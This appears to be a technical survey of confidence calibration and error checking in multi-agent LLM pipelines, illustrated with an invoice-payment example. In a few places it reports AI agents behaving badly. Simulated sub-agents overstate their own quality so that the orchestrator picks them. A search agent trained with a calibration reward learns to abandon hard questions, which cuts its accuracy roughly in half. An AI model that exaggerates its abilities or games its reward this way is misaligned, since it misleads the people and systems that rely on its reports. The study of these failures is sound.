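An orchestrator that picks sub-agents by their claimed quality also favors those that exaggerate. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated ten sub-agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality accurately, while three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest. Always picking the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55 over 100 tasks, compared with 0.68 for picking at random and 0.95 for picking by true quality.

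This result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the simulation gave poor agents the highest claims. When Prakash varied the share of exaggerating agents, the size of the exaggeration and the number of agents, choosing agents by their self-claims did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 settings, mostly those with at least 30% exaggerators and large exaggerations. The 0.95 is also a best case, because a real orchestrator would have to measure quality and would make some mistakes.

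A test with real Claude models adds little, because it had only ten tasks and the judge, Claude Sonnet, was also one of the candidates. Choosing the model with the highest self-claim scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random scored 9.30. The model with the highest claim was one that Prakash had restricted to answers of one or two sentences. Picking the highest claim can go wrong even when no agent is dishonest, because it favours whichever agent is most overconfident. A firm can avoid this by ranking sub-agents on its own records of their work.

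### Training on a calibration reward

Developers often train reasoning models by having them attempt many questions and rewarding right answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to that reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence *c*, and earns

*Y* − (*c* − *Y*)²,

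where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It might seem that a model could exploit this by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. But that earns nothing, while an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² − (*c* − *p*)² on average. The maximum is *p*², at *c* = *p*, so the best policy is to give the likeliest answer and report its true probability.

Some other proper scoring rules would fail here. The logarithmic score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, has no limit on its penalty. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence would earn 0.

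Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model had incomplete information. After ordinary training, the model answered 63.0% correctly, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as chance, and its calibration error was 0.37. With RLCR, the figures were 62.1%, 0.69 and 0.03.

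A firm could get much of this without retraining the agent. A second model, trained to predict the first one's errors, reached an AUROC of 0.66 and a calibration error of 0.07. The ordinary model's token probabilities had a higher AUROC than RLCR, at 0.72, but they were far too high and would need rescaling. RLCR did better on six unfamiliar sets of questions, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for the alternatives.

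#### Checking confidence during the reasoning

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) developed a successor called RLCM, which also uses confidence partway through the reasoning, in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They cut each chain of reasoning at several points and had the model answer several times from each. A small classifier uses the model's internal state at each point to predict how often those answers will be right. The model gets a reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for the gap in predicted confidence between points that mostly lead to right answers and points that mostly don't.

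On five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 61.8% with RLCM, with a calibration error of 0.091. Ordinary training gave 62.1% and 0.130, and RLCR gave 61.0% and 0.189. Before any of this training, the model's accuracy was 54.3% and its calibration error 0.101, so RLCM mainly avoided the damage to calibration that the other methods caused.

The comparison with RLCR is not quite fair, because RLCR used scores the model stated, while RLCM used scores from the classifier. When Wang and colleagues used the classifier for every variant, a Brier reward on the final answer gave a calibration error of 0.224 on one set of competition problems. A Brier reward at intermediate points gave 0.064, and RLCM gave 0.061, so nearly all the gain on that set came from using intermediate points. On the following year's problems, RLCM's gap-based reward helped more, with an error of 0.123 against 0.171 for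 the Brier reward at intermediate points.

RLCM's scores also partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Weighting votes among several answers by confidence raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%, compared with a gain of 0.4 points after ordinary training. On programming questions, which were not in the training, calibration error was 0.051 with RLCM and 0.130 with ordinary training, but on science and logic the difference was about 0.01. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so a firm that rents a model from a provider probably can't use it.

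### Search tools and code tools

An agent's tools can affect its confidence too. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model in three conditions: without a tool, prompted to use one, and trained to use one. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three.

| Tool and questions | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
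|---|---|---|---|
| Search, factual questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search, questions combining several facts | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Code, competition mathematics (2024) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Code, general mathematics | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Their explanation is that a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, whereas a faulty program often stops with an error message. That is plausible, but the search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical, so the subject may explain part of the difference. The code agents were still very confident in their wrong answers. Running code produces no error message when the mistake is in the input, as when C converts the Toronto invoice from the wrong currency.

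When Xuan and colleagues trained the search agent with the RLCR reward, its calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.94. But its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%, so a firm that looked only at calibration and AUROC would have chosen an agent about half as accurate. The agent had apparently learned to give up on hard questions. Under this reward, an attempt with a 20% chance of success, reported at 20% confidence, earns only 0.04 on average, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. Giving up also makes errors easy to identify, which would explain the high AUROC.

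To fix this, the researchers separated the rewards for right and wrong answers. A right answer earns at least one point, with a bonus for high confidence, and a wrong answer earns at most zero, with a penalty that grows with confidence. With these rewards, accuracy was 45.5%, calibration error was 0.30 and AUROC was 0.70. Reporting the true probability earns the most on average only if the bonus and the penalty have equal weights. Otherwise, reporting a confidence somewhat above or below it earns more.

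On 1,000 factual questions outside the training data, this reward cut calibration error by about two-thirds for all three models tested and improved their AUROC. It helped less with code on the 2024 competition problems, where calibration error fell only from 0.69 to 0.57. The models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that firms use for long tasks.

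### Scores from the record of the run

A firm can also ignore the agent's stated confidence and predict success from other evidence. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate 48 features from the token probabilities of a complete run. These include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and what it looks like at the start and end. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of the features into an estimated probability that the run succeeded.

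With 100 to 400 labelled runs, this simple model had lower and steadier error than neural networks on a factual test. It takes almost no compute to run, but the provider has to reveal token probabilities. The labels in the study came from another language model, which agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time.

It had mixed results on unfamiliar tasks. A version fitted to simple factual questions did about as well on questions that combine several facts as a version fitted to those questions directly. On graduate-level science questions, its calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.10 for a version fitted to them, and its AUROC was lower. A version fitted to a broad multiple-choice test had a calibration error of 0.50 on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.03 for a version fitted to that exam, but both had an AUROC of about 0.64. The transferred version's scores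 were far too high or too low, but their order was still useful, and a firm could correct their levels with some labelled examples of its own.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu also fitted one version to seven datasets together and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require planning and tools. Its calibration error was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a version fitted to GAIA itself, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.65 compared with 0.69. A ready-made calibrator may therefore be a reasonable start for a firm with few labels, but it is not a substitute for the firm's own records.

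### Learning from how tasks turn out

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) trains an agent's stated confidence on the outcome of the whole task. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B stated its chance of eventual success at every step in a simulated household. When the attempt ended, each statement earned a reward based on its Brier score. Training used six attempts at each task, and the agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

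Training reduced the calibration error over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of that drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails, which lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8 and 16%. Better evidence of a real improvement is that, among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56 and 66%.

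Training made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It did not make the agent better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, except during the first few steps in a second environment, a set of text games. This kind of score could help an orchestrator decide whether to give C a conversion at all, but it would be less useful for choosing between two of C's answers. Over complete runs, counting steps predicted failure better than the trained confidence did, presumably because failing attempts go on longer. But step counts can't help at the start of a run, when the orchestrator still has time to reassign the task.

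The choice of reward formula had little effect on ranking. On recorded shopping tasks, six formulas, including the improper absolute error, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 when no reward depended on confidence. The researchers trained the agent anew for each environment, so these results don't show how well the skill transfers to unfamiliar work. The AUROC of a model with 14 billion parameters improved only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.73.

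### Checking each step against professional guidelines

*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) describes GLEAN, a system that checks an agent's diagnosis against guidelines written by medical experts. GLEAN finds guidelines for the disease the agent has named, and a language model rates how well each step of the agent's work fits them. The system combines the ratings, giving later steps more weight, and a logistic regression fitted to 100 labelled runs converts the total into a probability. If the result is uncertain, GLEAN looks up another guideline for the same disease and two for competing diagnoses.

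The researchers tested it on hospital records for three abdominal diseases, with 2,000 runs for each of two agents, half of them correct. They also added the parts of the method one at a time, which shows what each contributes:

| Version of the check | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| + sees the steps of the run | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| + has a guideline | 0.79 | 0.26 |
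| + adds up ratings of each step | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| + logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The first four versions differ mainly in how well they separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. The regression barely improves this separation, but it removes most of the remaining calibration error. The guideline's content matters too, because replacing it with a blank placeholder lowered the full version's AUROC to 0.63. The same model made and rated the diagnoses, so a stronger checker can't explain the gain.

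GLEAN needs at least one model call per step for every guideline, but its final scores required only a small set of labels. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 runs rated its usefulness 4.67 out of 5. The tests cover only diseases with good written guidelines, so they provide little evidence about work without such standards. Invoice processing probably has enough written standards. If the firm's payment policy requires staff to confirm the currency of every foreign supplier, a checker that uses the policy could flag the Toronto invoice as doubtful.

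### Scoring separate claims

A single score for a whole response can hide one wrong statement among several right ones. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each response into short factual claims and scores them separately. For a model available only through its text output, a second model gives a confidence score for each claim. The system can also check how often the claim recurs across several responses. It then rescales the scores using labelled examples. With about four claims per response, this takes six model calls instead of one.

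B could use the same approach to report the supplier, the quantity, the currency and the total separately. A person could then check only the currency, which might take much less time than a full $20 review.

The method did badly on questions built around common misconceptions. Its calibration error with GPT-4o was 0.41, compared with 0.12 for rescaling the original scores. The model gave false claims high confidence scores, and asking about the claims one at a time didn't expose the error. Having one model cross-examine another gave a calibration error of 0.11 but took about ten calls. Neither splitting the response nor repeating the question is a good substitute for outside evidence when the model has the facts wrong.

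### New information or rescaled scores

Rescaling does not change the ranking of the scores, which is all AUROC measures, so the table shows calibration error and AUROC separately, before and after each method. The starting scores and tasks differ, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared directly.

| Source | Test | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Unfamiliar questions | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
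| Xuan and colleagues | Factual questions, 7-billion-parameter search agent | 0.36 → 0.24 | 0.56 → 0.64 |
| Zhang, Xiong and Wu | Graduate-level science | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.59 → 0.71 |
| *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* | Household tasks (AUROC for first three steps) | 0.42 → 0.05–0.12 | 0.69 → 0.74–0.79 |
| Zhang, Seedat and colleagues | Diagnosis, with extra guidelines for uncertain cases | 0.37 → 0.07 | 0.65 → 0.95 |
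| Abbasli and colleagues | GPT-4o on trivia | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.77 → 0.62 |

Every method except claim-level scoring added information about which outputs were wrong. On the trivia questions, claim-level scores were almost perfectly calibrated but ranked answers worse than the model's original token probabilities. GPT's bug-finding reviews in the study by Kaddour and colleagues had a similar weakness, since they lowered confidence in good and bad patches almost equally.

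Rescaling may account for most of the fall in calibration error, even when a method adds information. On the science questions, Zhang, Xiong and Wu found that rescaling the token probabilities of the last step gave a calibration error of 0.14, close to the full method's 0.10. But the features of the whole run raised the AUROC from 0.61 for those probabilities to 0.71. A firm should therefore compare any new method with a rescaled version of the scores it already has.

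Better ranking can save a lot of money. Suppose a check against the payment policy sorts B's 100 matches into 80 with one error and 20 with nine errors. The AUROC is then 0.89, and the firm pays $800, made up of $400 for reviews and $400 for the remaining error. With the scores of 0.98 and 0.82, it pays $1,400, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less than $6 per invoice.

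## What probability theory says about confidence in a chain of agents

Each threshold so far applies to one output, but a payment usually depends on several. If C converts the amount, B matches the invoice and the orchestrator prepares the payment, a mistake by any of them can cost the firm $400.

### Why 95% per step is not enough

If the agents' errors are independent, the probability that every part is right is the product of the separate probabilities. Three parts at 0.95 each give 0.857, so the payment carries an expected loss of $57, nearly three times the cost of a review. The payment should therefore go to a person for review, even though each agent has met the 0.95 threshold.

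Longer chains are less reliable. If each of ten parts has a 0.95 probability of success, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. For the whole task to reach 0.90, each part needs a probability of about 0.99 in a chain of ten and about 0.998 in a chain of 50. The firm should therefore apply its threshold to the payment as a whole and use it to calculate the probability each part needs. For three equally reliable parts, a threshold of 0.95 on the payment means about 0.983 on each.

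### When errors are not independent

Errors in a chain often have a common cause. A blurred scan, for instance, can mislead both C and B. If two steps succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. At 0.9 each and ρ = 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, so the chain succeeds 85.5% of the time instead of 81%. The chain does better because the errors overlap. More of them fall on the same invoices, which leaves more invoices with no error at all.

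Lin and colleagues point out that multiplying probabilities still gives the right answer for any chain, as long as each factor is the probability that a step succeeds *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. In this example, when the first step is right, the second is right 95% of the time rather than 90%, so the probability that both are right is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. An agent's ordinary confidence score is generally not this conditional probability.

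In their simplest example, two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both. The product of the two scores is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the scores are the same and still perfectly calibrated, but the task never succeeds. The individual scores therefore can't distinguish the two cases. For ten steps at 0.95, the probability that the whole task succeeds could be anywhere from 0.50, if no two errors coincide, to 0.95, if they always do.

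The same correlation also matters more late in a chain. Lin and colleagues show that the probability of success at step *k*, given a clean record so far, differs from its ordinary probability by

ρₖ√(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ))√((1 − *R*)/*R*),

where *R* is the probability of that clean record and ρₖ is its correlation with success at step *k*. For a step at 0.95 with a correlation of 0.1, the difference is 0.007 when *R* is 0.9 and 0.033 when *R* is 0.3. Adding up these differences gives a limit on how wrong the simple product can be. In a representative 20-step chain, that limit exceeds 1, and so is useless, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

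Positive correlation makes the product of the scores too low, but overconfidence makes it too high. Lin and colleagues compared the two effects on chains of four maths or trivia questions. Calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. In the one set-up with a detectable correlation, overconfidence raised the product by 0.47, while the correlation made a difference of only about 0.05. A low correlation was likely because the questions were unrelated. Still, a firm that multiplies scores should probably correct for overconfidence before it corrects for correlation.

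### When a failed step does not doom the task

All these products assume that a task fails if any step fails, but real chains can often recover. If C uses the wrong exchange rate, B may notice that the total no longer matches the purchase order and ask for a new conversion. If two independent steps each have a 0.9 chance of success, adding a final check that finds and repairs 60% of failures raises the overall success rate from 81% to 92.4%.

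Retries can help even more. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a chain in which an agent repeats each step until a check accepts the result. With a perfect check and unlimited attempts, the chain never fails. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time would take about 10.5 attempts on average, and if each check takes a tenth as much work as an attempt, the total work equals 11.6 attempts. If the check accepts every right result but also 40% of wrong ones, an accepted step is right 97.9% of the time, and the ten-step chain succeeds 81% of the time, up from 60% without checks. But the formula holds only if each attempt is independent of the others. If C reads "$" as US dollars every time, retries won't correct the Toronto invoice.

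An agent may be able to undo a mistake but not have enough time left to finish the task. Lin and colleagues ran two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in the simulated household ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. A planner built into the simulator measured how far the agent was from its goal, and a step counted as an error if it increased that distance. After a first error, the agents got back to where they had been in about 60% of runs, but they completed the task in only 10% (Qwen) and 8% (Llama). Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. Task difficulty may also explain part of it, because harder tasks would produce more errors and more failures.

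#### Counting a step as a success if the task can still succeed

One way to make the product correct is to change what counts as a successful step. Lin and colleagues describe a label under which a step succeeds if the task can still be completed afterwards. A repairable mistake then counts as a success, and the task succeeds exactly when every step does. This label also resolves the puzzle in the second coin example. If heads on the first step guarantees failure on the second, the first step has already failed, and a confidence of 0.5 in it was wrong.

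Nobody can observe this label during the run. Whether a correct payment is still possible after C's wrong conversion depends on what B, the orchestrator and any reviewer could do next. Researchers can estimate the answer for a maths problem by restarting from a saved point many times, but a firm can't send the same payment repeatedly to see how often it goes wrong. Estimating whether success is still possible is therefore about as hard as predicting the final result.

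### Forecasts during long runs

A firm can avoid multiplying the probabilities of each step by asking the agent, after each one, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues did this with four models and compared the forecasts at every step with the final outcomes. Two models answered questions by looking up articles, in at most six steps, and the two small models did household tasks. The table shows stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

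| Model | Step limit | Tasks completed | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6 | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50 | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four models became more overconfident as their runs went on, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. Averaging over the whole run hides much of this change. Qwen2.5-32B was 17 points too pessimistic after the first step and 32 points too optimistic after the sixth, but its calibration error across all steps was a moderate 0.125. Recalibrating all the forecasts with one curve cut that error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A firm should therefore measure and correct forecasts separately for different stages of a run.

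Stated confidence did not consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number. On the household tasks, the step number had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen's runs and 0.77 for Llama's, while stated confidence scored 0.53 and 0.29. The step number predicts well there because easy tasks finish early. For Qwen, the easiest type took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 and succeeded 13.5% of the time, so a run still going at step 40 will probably fail. Llama's stated confidence did worse than chance, presumably in part because it stayed high in the long runs that were failing.

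On the question-answering tasks, most runs were short and the step number carried little information. Gemini's stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step number did. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to tell which was better. The usefulness of an agent's forecast depends on the task, and a firm can easily check it by comparing the forecast with a step counter on past runs.

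The household runs also show correlation between steps. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of separate steps gave a 49% chance of no errors in the first 20 steps, but the actual figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The correlation depends heavily on how a successful step is defined. It was 0.04 when a step only had to avoid moving away from the goal and 0.40 when it had to move closer. These long runs come from one simulated environment and from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the numbers for a current commercial agent could be quite different.

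### Why agreement among similar agents is weak evidence

Correlated errors make a chain more likely to succeed when every step must be right, but they make one agent less useful as a check on another. Suppose two agents each decide whether an invoice matches, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of invoices and both are wrong on 1%, so a verdict they agree on is right 98.8% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are right on 85.5% and both are wrong on 5.5%, so an agreed verdict is right only 94.0% of the time. With its threshold of 0.95, the firm should pay in the first case and ask a person in the second. If the agents always err together, an agreed verdict is right 90% of the time, the same as a verdict from one agent.

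Language models' errors overlap. In the comparison by Kim and co-authors mentioned earlier, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the 60% chance of an identical wrong answer rose by only about two percentage points when the models came from the same company, so buying the second agent from another supplier may not help much. More accurate models also tended to share more of their wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher overlap, with failing models choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

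A common formula for the number of independent votes that *k* equally correlated judges are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

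Even that formula can understate the risk of the worst cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that, on open-ended maths, coding and science questions, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs implied. No method of voting or choosing among models can produce a right answer when every model is wrong. But the models almost never all failed together on multiple-choice questions.

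Using a checker from a different model family only partly reduces shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired 15 open-weight models as judges of true and false claims, using classifiers that read the models' internal states. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within a family. But both judges in a cross-family pair accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% within a family, and with another type of classifier the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. The chance of a shared mistake depends on each judge's own error rate as well as on the correlation, so a firm may gain more from a more accurate checker than from one that only comes from a different family.

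Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no labels. The firm asks each agent separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "this supplier's address is in Canada" and "this supplier's address is outside Canada". If both agents accept both claims, they must share at least one error. But the test misses a shared error if both agents accept the false claim and reject the true one.

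When agents share evidence that is misleading enough, their unanimous votes can be the ones that most need checking. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated the results for nine agents that vote on a yes-or-no question and are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2% of cases. If all nine rely on the same bad evidence in one case in ten, and this raises each agent's error rate to 90% in those cases, the majority is wrong 11.8% of the time overall and unanimous votes are wrong 24% of the time. With a budget to check about a quarter of the cases, checking the closest votes leaves an error rate of 10.0%, compared with 9.4% for checking at random and 6.7% for checking unanimous votes first. If the bad evidence raises the error rate only to 80%, checking close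 votes works better than checking unanimous ones. These are calculations rather than tests of real agents, but the three coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were usually wrong when they agreed.

Agents that read one another's answers can make the problem worse, because the rest may adopt one agent's early, confident mistake. Lin and colleagues describe a method that removes messages between agents and discounts any vote that changes as a result. A simpler precaution is to have each agent give its verdict before it sees the others'.

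### Where to put a fixed number of checks

The firm can check an invoice after C converts it, after B matches it, or after the orchestrator prepares the payment. Suppose each of these steps introduces 40 errors per 1,000 invoices, and no invoice has more than one error. A check catches 75% of the errors made in the step just before it, 60% of those made one step earlier, and 50% of those made two steps earlier, and the firm corrects every error it catches. The table shows how many errors remain if the checks all miss the same errors and if they miss errors independently.

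| Checks on each invoice | Errors left if checks miss the same errors | Errors left if checks miss errors independently |
|---|---|---|
| One, after C | 90 | 90 |
| One, after B | 66 | 66 |
| One, just before payment | 46 | 46 |
| Three, one after each step | 30 | 16 |
| Three, all just before payment | 46 | 8 |

A single check works best just before payment, because an earlier one can't catch errors made after it. If the firm runs the same check three times, it should spread the checks out, because repeating the check at the end adds nothing. Three quite different checks work best at the end, where each can catch every kind of error.

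Spreading three identical checks over the chain prevents 16 more errors per 1,000 invoices than a single final check, which saves $6,400. The two extra checks per invoice are therefore worthwhile if each costs less than $3.20, as an automated check would but a $20 review would not. Early checks may save somewhat more, because B doesn't have to redo a match that it based on a wrong conversion.

The assumption that old errors are harder to find comes from an experiment in Singh and Pawar's *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026). They built a chain of four agents that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. They planted 346 wrong numbers after the first step. GPT-4o, reading the output without the source documents, detected 72% of them at that point, 60% after the calculations and 51% in the final report. A wrong cost figure is easier to recognise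 than a wrong growth rate calculated from it.

Singh and Pawar also compared automated checks after each of the first three agents with a single check at the end. Only 16% of the planted errors survived the checks at each hand-off, compared with 58% with the final check and 61% with no check. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of early checks, because nobody could correct the errors that the final check flagged. All the errors also came from the first step, which favours a check right after it. That first check alone caught 75% of the planted errors, and all three together caught 77%, so repeating the check added very little.

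A simple model by Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, describes what happens in longer chains. Each step makes a new error with probability *g*, and a check on its input catches a fraction *a* of the errors it inherits. If a fraction *m* of inputs are wrong, the fraction of outputs that are wrong is

*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*)*m*.

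If each step has a 4% chance of introducing an error (*g* = 0.04) and there are no checks, 34% of outputs are wrong after ten steps. If each step also checks its input and catches 75% of inherited errors, the share never rises above about 5.3%, however long the chain. Even perfect input checks would leave the 4% of errors made in the last step, so the firm still needs a check after it. The model assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching an inherited error, but Singh and Pawar's results suggest that repeated checks mostly miss the same errors.

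Checking everything can also be poor value. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks without step-by-step checks. Having a verifier choose among three candidate actions at every step raised that to 76.2% but multiplied the total cost by 2.16. When the budget is limited, *Sherlock* (2025) proposes prioritizing checks of the last step, then the first steps, then the steps that combine the most inputs. In the invoice example, a firm that can afford two identical checks should likewise put one just before payment. The other can go after either B or C, since both leave 36 errors.

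### Passing probabilities up the chain

A single confidence score leaves out information that the next agent could use. Suppose C reports "US dollars, 0.70". This gives B the chance that the answer is wrong, but not the alternative. If C instead reports a 70% chance of US dollars and a 30% chance of Canadian dollars, B can combine that with the supplier's address. If a Toronto address is nine times as likely on a Canadian-dollar invoice as on a US-dollar one, the probability of Canadian dollars rises to 79%.

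Summaries of votes lose information in the same way. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model, three team leaders each collect three votes. If two teams each cast two votes in favour and the third casts none, two of the three leaders report a majority in favour, although only four of the nine agents voted that way. Reporting the vote counts instead avoids this mistake.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that orchestrators should follow the rules of probability even if the agents below them don't. The orchestrator would keep a probability for each possible outcome and treat every message from an agent as imperfect evidence. For a yes-or-no question, the update is

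new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^α,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the message is if the answer is yes than if it is no. The weight α makes the orchestrator discount evidence that is unreliable or repeats what it already has. The orchestrator would consult another agent only if the expected benefit exceeded the cost.

After the first of the two agents with 10% error rates approves a match, the odds that the match is right are 9 to 1. A second, independent approval multiplies those odds by 9, which raises the probability to 98.8%. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 94.0%. This corresponds to an α of about 0.25, meaning the second approval counts about a quarter as much as an independent one.

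This is a position rather than a tested design, and Papamarkou and colleagues present their examples as starting points, not complete systems. Lin and colleagues describe a version in which every component reports a full probability distribution, but they found no agent system in their survey that implements it. Choosing α is also difficult, because separate error rates for B and C don't determine how often both are wrong about the same invoice. To estimate that, the firm would need labelled records of B's and C's work on the same invoices.

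## How causal and game theory divide blame and credit

Suppose C gives B a wrong exchange rate, B skips its check against the bank's published rate, and the firm overpays a supplier by $400. Under the but-for test, the usual test for causation, a mistake is a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. The firm would have paid the right amount if C had given the right rate or if B had run its check, which would have caught the error. Both mistakes pass the test, so a benchmark that records one decisive error per failure has to leave one of them out.

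### Degrees of responsibility

The but-for test fails when agents duplicate each other's work. Suppose three agents look up the rate, the orchestrator uses the majority answer, and all three give the same wrong rate. If any one of them had been right, the other two would have outvoted it. So none of the three mistakes counts as a cause under the test, although together they caused the overpayment.

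Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by allowing hypothetical changes elsewhere. They start from a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to other circumstances. That change must leave the outcome as it was for as long as the act itself stays the same. The degree of responsibility is then

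1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. An act that is not a cause has a degree of zero.

In the vote on the exchange rate, each agent's answer would have been decisive if one other agent had been right, so *k* is 1 and each agent has a degree of 1/2. If only two of the three agents are wrong, each of them is already decisive and has a degree of 1, while the agent that is right has a degree of 0. Chockler and Halpern's example is an election won 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

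Lawyers have a similar idea, the NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with the structural definition. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. When all three agents vote wrong, any two of their votes are sufficient for a wrong majority, and each vote is necessary to its pair, so all three agents are causes.

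Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so the firm can't use them directly to split a $400 bill. C and B each have a degree of 1 for the first overpayment, and the three voters' degrees add up to 1.5. The degrees measure how much redundancy a system has. Chockler and Halpern note that if a component's degree of responsibility for a good outcome is 1/3, the system can survive the simultaneous failure of two components. A firm could calculate this before anything goes wrong and look for agents with a degree of 1, since a failure by any one of them would stop the payment.

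The result can depend on how the investigator models the case. Suppose two agents submit the same wrong payment, and the bank pays the first and rejects the second as a duplicate. Under the but-for test, the first agent's submission did not cause the wrong payment, because the bank would otherwise have paid the second. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the first submission is correctly identified as the cause, provided the model includes the bank's rejection of the duplicate as a separate event. But its degree of responsibility is 1 if the investigator may suppose that the bank would have rejected the second submission even without the first, and 1/2 if the investigator rules that out as unrealistic.

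People seem to judge responsibility in a broadly similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which members of a group counted triangles and observers judged who was responsible for the group's result. A version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted those judgements better than either a simple counterfactual test or a measure based on how far off each person's count was.

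### What the agent could have known

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame. The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

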